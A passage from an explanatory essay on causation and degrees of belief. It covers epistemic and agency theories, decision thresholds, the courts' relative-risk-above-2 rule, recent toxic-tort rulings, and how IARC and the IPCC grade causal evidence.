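Williamson has an easier answer to the objection that a fact about belief cannot explain a storm. He agrees that it cannot, and holds that the mechanism in the atmosphere explains the storm. "Low pressure caused it" is a short way of indicating that such a mechanism exists. He also admits that standards of evidence may vary with what is at stake, since a person who would suffer badly from overlooking a cause may want to keep more causal graphs under consideration. He hopes that complete evidence would remove such differences. If it did not, he would either accept that causation depends a little on the reasoner or restrict causal facts to those on which all ideal reasoners agreed.

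### Causes as means

Menzies and Price's agency theory of 1993 connects causation with people in another way. On this theory, a cause is an effective means for a free agent to bring about its effect. Price (2014) explains in *Causation, Intervention and Agency* that it was modelled on a familiar theory of colour, on which a thing is red if it would look red to a normal observer in standard conditions. A tomato in a dark cupboard is still red, because it would look red in daylight. Similarly, one event can cause another with no agent present, if an agent could have brought about the second by bringing about the first.

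The theory uses the probabilities that an agent should assign when she imagines acting freely. Given the weather records, if the sailor moved the barometer's needle on a whim, she should expect a storm 16 per cent of the time, the same as if she had left it alone. So the barometer is not a cause of storms, even for someone who has never heard of air pressure, provided she is right about what moving the needle would do. Means can be more or less effective, which gives the theory a measure of causal strength, but whether something is a means at all is a yes-or-no question.

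Woodward objected that this makes causation too subjective. Price answers that the view is closer to Woodward's than Woodward thinks, but still subjective. He also now prefers to describe the project as a kind of anthropology, which explains why creatures like us came to speak of causes and leaves aside what causation is. This deals with the worry that "bringing about" is already a causal notion. An anthropologist can describe early humans as causing things, as long as those humans did not need the word "cause" to start talking about causes. *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018) raises the objection that the link with agency cannot account for all the conditions under which we talk about causes. Even a complete explanation of causal talk would not show that causes depend on anyone's credence.

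### Disagreement and doubt

Fisher and Hill disagreed about whether smoking causes lung cancer, and one of them was wrong. If each had only been reporting his own credences, both could have been right, and they would not have been disagreeing. The epistemic theory avoids this problem. On that theory, Fisher was wrong because complete evidence would establish the link, though he might still have been reasonable in 1957. Shan and colleagues distinguish whether a claim is appropriate given the evidence from whether later research confirms it. Two people could disagree without either being wrong only where the optimal methods give different answers.

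As with the two migraine tablets, doubt about a cause can look exactly like a weak cause. A woman in a strange house is 50 per cent sure that a switch controls the lamp, and she knows that if it does, it works every time. Her neighbour knows that his switch controls his lamp, but a loose contact makes it work at random half the time. Each has a credence of 0.5 that the lamp will light if they press the switch, and 0 if they do not. If we put these credences into Suppes's definition, the switches are equally strong causes. But if both people press their switches and the lamps light, she becomes certain that hers will light next time, while he stays at 0.5. In Williamson's terms, she began with two possible graphs, only one of which had an arrow, and he had one graph with an arrow of strength 0.5.

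### Which way does the arrow point?

Probability raising works equally well in both directions. For any cause C and effect E,

P(E | C) / P(E) = P(C | E) / P(C)

because both sides equal the probability of C and E together, divided by the product of their separate probabilities. In the weather records, low pressure raises the probability of a storm from 0.16 to 0.60, which is 3.75 times. A storm raises the probability that the pressure was low from 0.20 to 0.75, which is also 3.75 times. Yet storms did not cause the low pressure that came before them.

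Suppes and Reichenbach solved this by requiring the cause to come first. That gives the right answer here, but it does not explain why causes should come first, and it excludes by definition causes simultaneous with their effects. Credences don't supply the direction either, since a detective reasons from effects to causes as easily as from causes to effects. The agency theory has a better explanation, because we do one thing in order to get another, and no one could lower yesterday's pressure by making a storm today. On the epistemic theory, the order of events and the results of manipulating things are part of the evidence, so a rational reasoner learns the direction of causation from them.

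### What is a credence of 0.7 about?

A credence is always a credence in some claim, such as a doctor's 0.7 credence that a tablet relieves migraine. If "the tablet relieves migraine" meant only "my credence that the tablet relieves migraine is at least 0.9", the definition would be circular, and we would never learn what the doctor is 0.7 sure of. Evidence could not count against the claim either. Someone with a credence of 0.95 would be right to assert it and someone with a credence of 0.2 would be right to deny it, because each person's own credence would settle whether it was true.

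A better explanation of the claim is "my credence in relief is higher given the tablet than overall", since this at least concerns relief. But the doctor knows roughly what her own credences are, so she could be nearly certain that they follow this pattern and still be only 0.7 sure that the tablet works, perhaps because she suspects that patients with milder migraines are more likely to take it.

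The epistemic theory can do better by allowing the doctor to be 0.7 sure that complete evidence would establish the link. Although this reading fits awkwardly with Williamson's view that causal beliefs are not beliefs about causation, Shan and colleagues need something like it, since they want a method for deciding how confident to be in unsettled claims. But what complete evidence would establish does not depend on the doctor's confidence, so even this theory, which ties causation very closely to belief, does not make a causal relation a degree of belief.

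A determined defender of the graded view could borrow an idea from the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. In the 1930s he showed that if the order of a coin's tosses makes no difference to someone's credences, then those credences are the same as if she were unsure of the coin's bias. We can therefore describe her credences about the tosses without mentioning a bias. Similarly, we could describe the doubt of the woman with the strange switch without using the word "cause". Her credence is 0.5 that the lamp will light on the first press, and 1 that it will light on the second if it lit on the first.

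This shows that a credence about a cause need not be about a causal fact beyond what happens to lamps. But it works only because the credences are about what happens when she presses the switch. Credences about when the switch is down and the lamp is lit would not be enough, since someone else might put the switch down whenever he turned the lamp on by other means. Although her credences differ from her neighbour's, whether her lamp lights depends on the wiring.

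## When must a degree of belief become a yes or no?

The woman in the strange house can stay 50 per cent sure that her switch controls the lamp for as long as she likes. A company that is 50 per cent sure that one of its solvents causes kidney disease has to replace the solvent or keep using it, and it keeps using it until it decides. Courts and regulators also have only a few possible actions, although their evidence may support any credence from 0 to 1, so they need a threshold for changing what they do.

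### Where to cut the scale

Suppose that acting on a causal claim gains B, compared with not acting, if the claim is true, and loses K if it is false. For someone with a credence of p, acting is worthwhile when

pB > (1 − p)K

and rearranging this gives

p > K / (K + B)

Suppose replacing the solvent would cost £1 million and, if the solvent is harmful, would prevent illness costing £10 million. The company pays for the replacement whether or not the solvent is harmful, so B is £9 million and K is £1 million, and it should act once its credence exceeds 0.1. Waiting until it was 95 per cent sure would demand far more evidence than the decision needs.

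Causal strength affects the threshold through B. If the solvent is a weaker cause, so that replacing it would prevent only £2 million worth of illness, B is 1 and the threshold rises to 0.5. Two managers who are equally sure that the solvent does some harm can therefore reasonably disagree about replacing it.

The company might also be able to find out more before deciding. With a perfect test, it would replace the solvent only if the solvent was harmful. At a credence of 0.1, replacing the solvent straight away has an expected gain of zero, while testing first has an expected gain of 0.1 × £9 million, or £900,000, before the cost of the test. The test is worth £90,000 at a credence of 0.01 and £100,000 at 0.9. Leaving aside any harm done while it waits, the company should pay most for evidence when its credence is close to the threshold.

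In the eighteenth century the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only if its degree of belief in guilt is above 10/11, or about 0.91. In a civil case, wrongly taking money from a defendant seems about as bad as wrongly refusing it to a plaintiff, so K and B are equal and the threshold is 0.5. This is roughly what lawyers mean by "more likely than not".

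### A relative risk above 2

*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for US judges, distinguishes general causation (whether a substance can cause a disease) from specific causation (whether it caused one person's disease). This is close to the distinction between type and token causation. Epidemiologists study general causation, but someone who sues a manufacturer has to prove both.

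Many US courts have got from one to the other by using the relative risk, the ratio measure of strength. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 people get a disease without exposure to a chemical, and 30 in every 1,000 get it with exposure. About 10 of the 30 would have fallen ill anyway and 20 would not. If we know nothing else about an exposed patient, the probability that the chemical caused her illness is 20/30. In general, where RR is the relative risk,

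probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

The attributable fraction among the exposed is (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the relative risk. It is 0.67 for a relative risk of 3 and 0.33 for a relative risk of 1.5, and it exceeds one half only if the relative risk exceeds 2.

Schachtman, in *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*, quotes a federal court that reasoned this way in 1982 about people who developed the nerve disorder Guillain-Barré syndrome after a swine flu vaccination. Schachtman, a critic of many plaintiffs' experts, says the first edition of the judges' manual set the threshold at "a relative risk greater than 2.0" in 1994. A federal appeals court held in 2009 that Texas law requires a doubling of the risk.

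The rule treats similar cases very differently. With a relative risk of 1.9, the chemical caused the illness in about 47 of every 100 exposed patients, and none of the 100 receives anything. With a relative risk of 2.1, it caused the illness in about 52, and all 100 receive full damages. In 1984 the legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed paying every patient in proportion to the probability of causation, so each of the first 100 would get 47 per cent of her damages. That would remove the cutoff at one half, but it would pay people whose illness probably had another cause.

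### What the formula can miss

In 1988 the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins showed that the formula can understate the probability of causation. It counts only excess cases, meaning people who would not otherwise have had the disease by the end of the study. But a chemical can also bring forward a disease that someone would have developed by then anyway. They called all cases to which the exposure contributed "etiologic cases". Every excess case is etiologic, but not every etiologic case is an excess case.

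Suppose researchers follow people to age 75 and find 10 cases of cancer per 1,000 without exposure and 15 per 1,000 with it. The formula gives a probability of 5/15, or 0.33. Now suppose the chemical also made four of the other ten exposed patients ill at 60 instead of 70. It then contributed to 9 of the 15 cases, or 0.6, but a count at 75 would not show that four of them came early. A court would have to decide whether getting cancer ten years early counts as harm. It seems odd to say it does not, though the damages might be smaller.

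The formula can also fail when a chemical harms some people and protects others. In 2000 Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out how far wrong it can be. They defined the probability of necessity as the probability that someone who was exposed and fell ill would have stayed well without the exposure. If x is the risk with exposure and y the risk without it, and nothing confounds the two, this probability lies between

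(x − y) / x and (1 − y) / x

where we replace the upper limit with 1 if it comes out larger than 1. The lower limit is the courts' formula. In the cancer example the limits are 0.33 and 1. The chemical may have caused five new cases and prevented none, or it may have prevented all ten of the usual cases and caused fifteen others, and both would produce the same totals. If we know that it never prevents the disease, the probability is exactly 0.33.

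The range is narrower when the outcome is common. In a 1995 trial by the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, about 39 per cent of stroke patients who received the clot-dissolving drug tPA had little or no disability three months later, compared with 26 per cent of those who received a placebo. Suppose a doctor wrongly withheld the drug and the patient became disabled. The risk of disability was 0.74 without the drug and 0.61 with it, so the probability that the drug would have prevented her disability is between 0.18 and 0.53. That probability could exceed one half only if the drug also disabled many people who would have recovered without it. Hund (2026), in *Moving from Medical Risk to Medicolegal Causation*, describes how experts and sometimes courts have struggled with such cases.

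Tian and Pearl also showed that combining a trial with ordinary records can prove more than either can alone. In their invented example, 16 of 1,000 people assigned a drug in the trial die, compared with 14 of 1,000 assigned no drug. The relative risk is only 1.14, and the courts' formula gives 0.125. Among people who choose for themselves, however, 2 of the 1,000 who take the drug die, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who do not.

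Based on the trial, we would expect 28 of these 2,000 people (1.4 per cent) to die if none of them had taken the drug. But 28 of them died without taking it, which accounts for all the expected deaths. So the two who took the drug and died would both have lived without it, and the probability of necessity is 1. This holds only if the trial applies exactly to the people in the records, and with so few deaths, chance could easily change the result. Still, the argument shows that a relative risk close to 1 does not rule out a drug as the cause of a particular death.

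### Recent rulings

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes summaries of US law that courts often follow. Its draft *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* accepts the doubling argument as reasonable when a court has nothing more specific to go on, but calls it "usually inappropriate" to require a doubling. One reason is that evidence about the individual can change the probability. Suppose an inherited mutation that few people carry accounts for 6 of the 10 cases that occur without exposure. A plaintiff without the mutation belongs to a group with about four background cases and five caused by the chemical, so the probability that the chemical caused her case is about 5/9, or 0.56, although the relative risk in the whole population is 1.5.

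The draft also imagines a laboratory worker, Abby, who breathed two solvents from different manufacturers. Neither solvent raises the risk enough to prove causation, but together they do. Suppose that each adds 70 per cent to the background risk. If she had breathed only one, the probability that it caused her illness would be 0.7/1.7, or 0.41. Together the solvents have a probability of 1.4/2.4, or 0.58, and the draft makes both manufacturers liable. Yet the probability that a given one of them caused her illness is only 0.7/2.4, or 0.29. The Institute evidently cares more about Abby being compensated than about each company passing the threshold on its own.

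In July 2026 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in a case brought by families who blamed paracetamol for autism and ADHD. A lower court had excluded all five of their original experts. According to the opinion in FindLaw's *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co*, the appeals judges restored three, including Andrea Baccarelli, a co-author of the 2025 review of 46 studies. Most of the studies had found risk ratios between 1 and 2. The judges accepted Baccarelli's explanation that epidemiologists have no general rule for how large an association must be to count as causal. They also noted that epidemiologists accept some causes with smaller ratios, such as second-hand smoke for lung cancer. They expressly did not decide whether paracetamol causes either condition.

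In *Acetaminophen*, Schachtman (2026) replies that the judges confused a causal association with a strong one. Because the other evidence is good, scientists agree that radon in homes causes lung cancer in non-smokers, but with a ratio of about 1.2, they still call the association weak. He also quotes the cancer researchers Breslow and Day, who warned in 1980 that bias or confounding can easily produce relative risks below 2. In September, the defendants asked the court to reconsider.

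The number 2 has two different uses here. Breslow and Day offered it as a rule of thumb for how far to trust an association, which bears on general causation, while the courts' doubling rule uses it to judge whether an exposure probably caused one patient's disease. The association between paracetamol and autism, with an older pooled ratio of 1.19, might be causal, but the probability that the drug caused any one child's autism would be only 0.16. One study that measured the drug in newborns' first stools found a ratio of 2.43 for ADHD, with an interval from 1.41 to 4.21. The formula gives a probability of 0.59, but the interval runs from 0.29 to 0.76, so even this study does not clearly put a child above one half.

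Specific causation was the main obstacle in the lawsuits claiming that Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder caused ovarian cancer. In January a court-appointed official recommended letting experts testify that talc can cause the disease (Claims Journal, *Experts Can Testify About Suspected J&J Talc Cancer Link, Special Master Recommends*, 2026). But in May the plaintiffs' two experts on specific causation conceded that no reliable method can distinguish a cancer caused by talc from any other ovarian cancer, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Now That Is a Case Vetting Order*. In July the judge ordered all 69,000 plaintiffs to show why the court should not dismiss their claims. *Judge Casts Doubt on 69,000 Cases Alleging J&J Talc Caused Cancer* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes her asking "how can any plaintiff here meet her burden". Five days after the order, Johnson & Johnson announced a proposed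 $5.5 billion settlement, Law360 reported.

The experts' concession alone does not settle the matter. When the relative risk is 3, nobody can tell which 20 of the 30 patients the chemical made ill, but each has a 0.67 probability of being one of them. But the measured ratio for talc is much lower. A 2018 meta-analysis by Penninkilampi and Eslick gave an odds ratio of 1.31, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.24. A plaintiff could raise that figure by ruling out other causes, but only if doctors knew what most of them were.

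Congress has sometimes moved the threshold. A 2022 law lets people sue over contaminated drinking water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina, if the water was "at least as likely as not" the cause of their illness, in the words of the Justice Department's *Camp Lejeune Justice Act Claims*. Evenly balanced evidence on that question therefore favors the person suing. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina's *In re Camp Lejeune Water Litigation* (2026), three judges held that this standard does not allow scientists to relax their methods to match. Experts who build the legal standard into their methods, they wrote, take over the job of whoever decides the facts. The judges did not exclude any testimony at that stage, but told both sides to identify the opinions the ruling affects.

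### Cancer hazards

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, assesses only general causation. Its expert panels group substances and activities by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer.

| Group | IARC's term | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "carcinogenic to humans" | tobacco smoking, processed meat |
| 2A | "probably carcinogenic to humans" | talc, red meat |
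| 2B | "possibly carcinogenic to humans" | aspartame |
| 3 | "not classifiable as to its carcinogenicity to humans" | coffee |

A panel usually puts something in Group 1 when it finds "sufficient" evidence in humans, meaning that it has ruled out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. Evidence is "limited" if a causal explanation is credible but the panel cannot rule out those alternatives. Something with only limited evidence in humans goes in Group 2B, or in 2A if there is also sufficient evidence in animals. In 2024 a panel moved talc to 2A based on limited evidence about ovarian cancer in humans, sufficient evidence in animals and strong evidence about mechanisms.

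The groups do not measure causal strength. When IARC put processed meat in Group 1 in 2015, it estimated that eating 50 grams a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18 per cent. If someone who ate that much developed bowel cancer, the courts' formula would give a probability of 0.15 that the meat caused it. The World Health Organization cited estimates that diets high in processed meat cause about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide, and tobacco about a million. Many newspapers still reported that bacon was as dangerous as smoking.

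The groups are not exact measures of credence either. IARC warns that "probably" and "possibly" have no quantitative significance, so "probably carcinogenic" does not mean that the credence is above 0.5. Until 2019 there was also a Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic to humans", which had only ever contained one chemical, caprolactam. That is not very surprising, because evidence against a link builds up slowly, as it did with the unaffected mice. Coffee had been in Group 2B because of a suspected link with bladder cancer. In 2016, after the evidence for that link had weakened, a panel moved coffee to "not classifiable" rather than to Group 4.

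### Climate change

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, attaches numbers to many of its terms. Over successive reports, it has become more confident that people are warming the planet.

| Report | Claim about causes | IPCC's term | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | "a discernible human influence on global climate" | "the balance of evidence suggests" | none |
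| 2001 | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming of the last 50 years | "likely" | 66 to 90% |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases from human activity caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century | "very likely" | over 90% |
| 2013 | Human influence was "the dominant cause" of warming since the mid-twentieth century | "extremely likely" | 95 to 100% |
| 2021 | Human influence "has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land" | "unequivocal" | none |

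If we take the lowest probability in each range, the odds rose from about 2 to 1 in 2001 to 19 to 1 in 2013. Moving someone that far would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 10.

But the claim changed between reports. Those of 2001, 2007 and 2013 concern whether people caused *most* of the warming, which is partly a claim about strength. Those of 1995 and 2021 concern whether people had any influence, which is easier to establish. Someone could find it unequivocal that humans have warmed the planet and still be only 95 per cent sure that they caused more than half the warming. In 2021 the panel gave the amount separately. Its best estimate was that humans had caused 1.07°C of warming since the late nineteenth century, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C.

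These terms still divide a continuous scale, but the divisions matter less because a reader can recover a range of probabilities from the words. A city deciding whether to build a sea wall can compare "over 90%" with its own threshold. The words are less reliable without the numbers. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues found that readers of IPCC sentences took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended.

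### Do scientists have to decide?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid the kind of judgement that courts make. Their work includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses, and because evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, they have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a question of values. Rudner compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. If wrongly accepting the claim about the drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold for accepting it is a probability of 0.999. For the buckles, a ratio of 3 might be more reasonable, which would put the threshold at 0.75.

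Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. He thought they could not choose the right threshold anyway, because people use one hypothesis for many purposes. The probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus might be high enough for us to give it to animals but not to children. If a scientist announces only that she accepts the hypothesis, people deciding whether to use the vaccine cannot tell whether the hypothesis is probable enough for their purpose.

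Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.97 has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.97. Jeffrey's position seems stronger, because a scientist can be 0.97 sure that the vaccine is safe without accepting any further claim about her own credence.

A better objection is that scientists make many yes-or-no decisions before they have a probability to report. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), discussed studies in which pathologists looked for tumours in the livers of rats that had eaten dioxin. The pathologists disagreed about how to classify some borderline slides. Counting a doubtful growth as a tumour risks overstating the danger of dioxin, and leaving it out risks understating that danger. A pathologist could in principle report a probability for every slide, but researchers would also have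 to do so for every decision about which rats to exclude and which statistical model to use, and no one does this.

The Camp Lejeune judges want something close to Jeffrey's division of labour, in which experts assess the evidence by the usual methods of their field and the law sets the threshold. But they also described a common method in which an expert must find a statistically significant association before considering whether it is causal, which usually means that a 95 per cent confidence interval must exclude a ratio of 1. The 95 per cent figure is a convention, and adopting it required a value judgement about how to balance false alarms against missed effects. The American Law Institute recognises this more openly, noting that the costs of different errors may affect scientists' judgements about causation. Experts who change the figure to help a client still deserve suspicion.

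### Twenty claims at 0.95

Suppose a scientist accepts every claim in which her credence is at least 0.95, and she has exactly that credence in each of twenty independent claims. The probability that all twenty are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. She accepts each claim, but she should think that at least one is probably false.

Raising the threshold only increases the number of claims needed to produce the problem. With a threshold of 0.99, 69 independent claims that each just meet it are more likely than not to include a false one. In 1961 the philosopher Henry Kyburg illustrated the problem with a lottery. If there are 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a probability of 0.999 of losing. Anyone who accepts that each ticket will lose, and also accepts whatever follows from what she accepts, must conclude that no ticket will win, which she knows to be false.

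The claims need not be independent. If a single laboratory error would make all twenty false, and nothing else could make any of them false, the probability that all are true is 0.95. If no two can be false together, that probability is zero, because the chance that one of them is false is twenty times 5 per cent, or 100 per cent. A scientist who knows only that each claim has a probability of 0.95 therefore cannot work out the probability that all twenty are true.

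Jeffrey's approach avoids the problem, since a scientist who keeps to probabilities never has to assert that all twenty claims are true. A regulator can also approve twenty chemicals without contradiction. If she is 95 per cent sure that each is harmless, and the risks are independent, she should be 64 per cent sure that at least one is harmful. Approving each one may still be the best decision, but she should not tell the public that all twenty are safe, and she has good reason to keep checking them.

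The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen pointed out in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) that the same problem arises in court when a plaintiff has to prove several things. Suppose that a chemical is associated with a relative risk of 3, and a jury is 0.7 sure that the association is causal. If the chemical can cause the disease, the formula gives a probability of 0.67 that it caused this woman's illness. A jury that asks separately whether the chemical can cause the disease and, if so, whether it caused hers will answer "more likely than not" both times. Yet the probability that it caused her illness is 0.7 × 0.67, or about 0.47, so she should lose. The American Law Institute's draft avoids this mistake by treating exposure, general causation and specific causation as ways of organising the evidence, not as separate things to prove. The jury then decides only whether the chemical more probably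 than not caused her disease.
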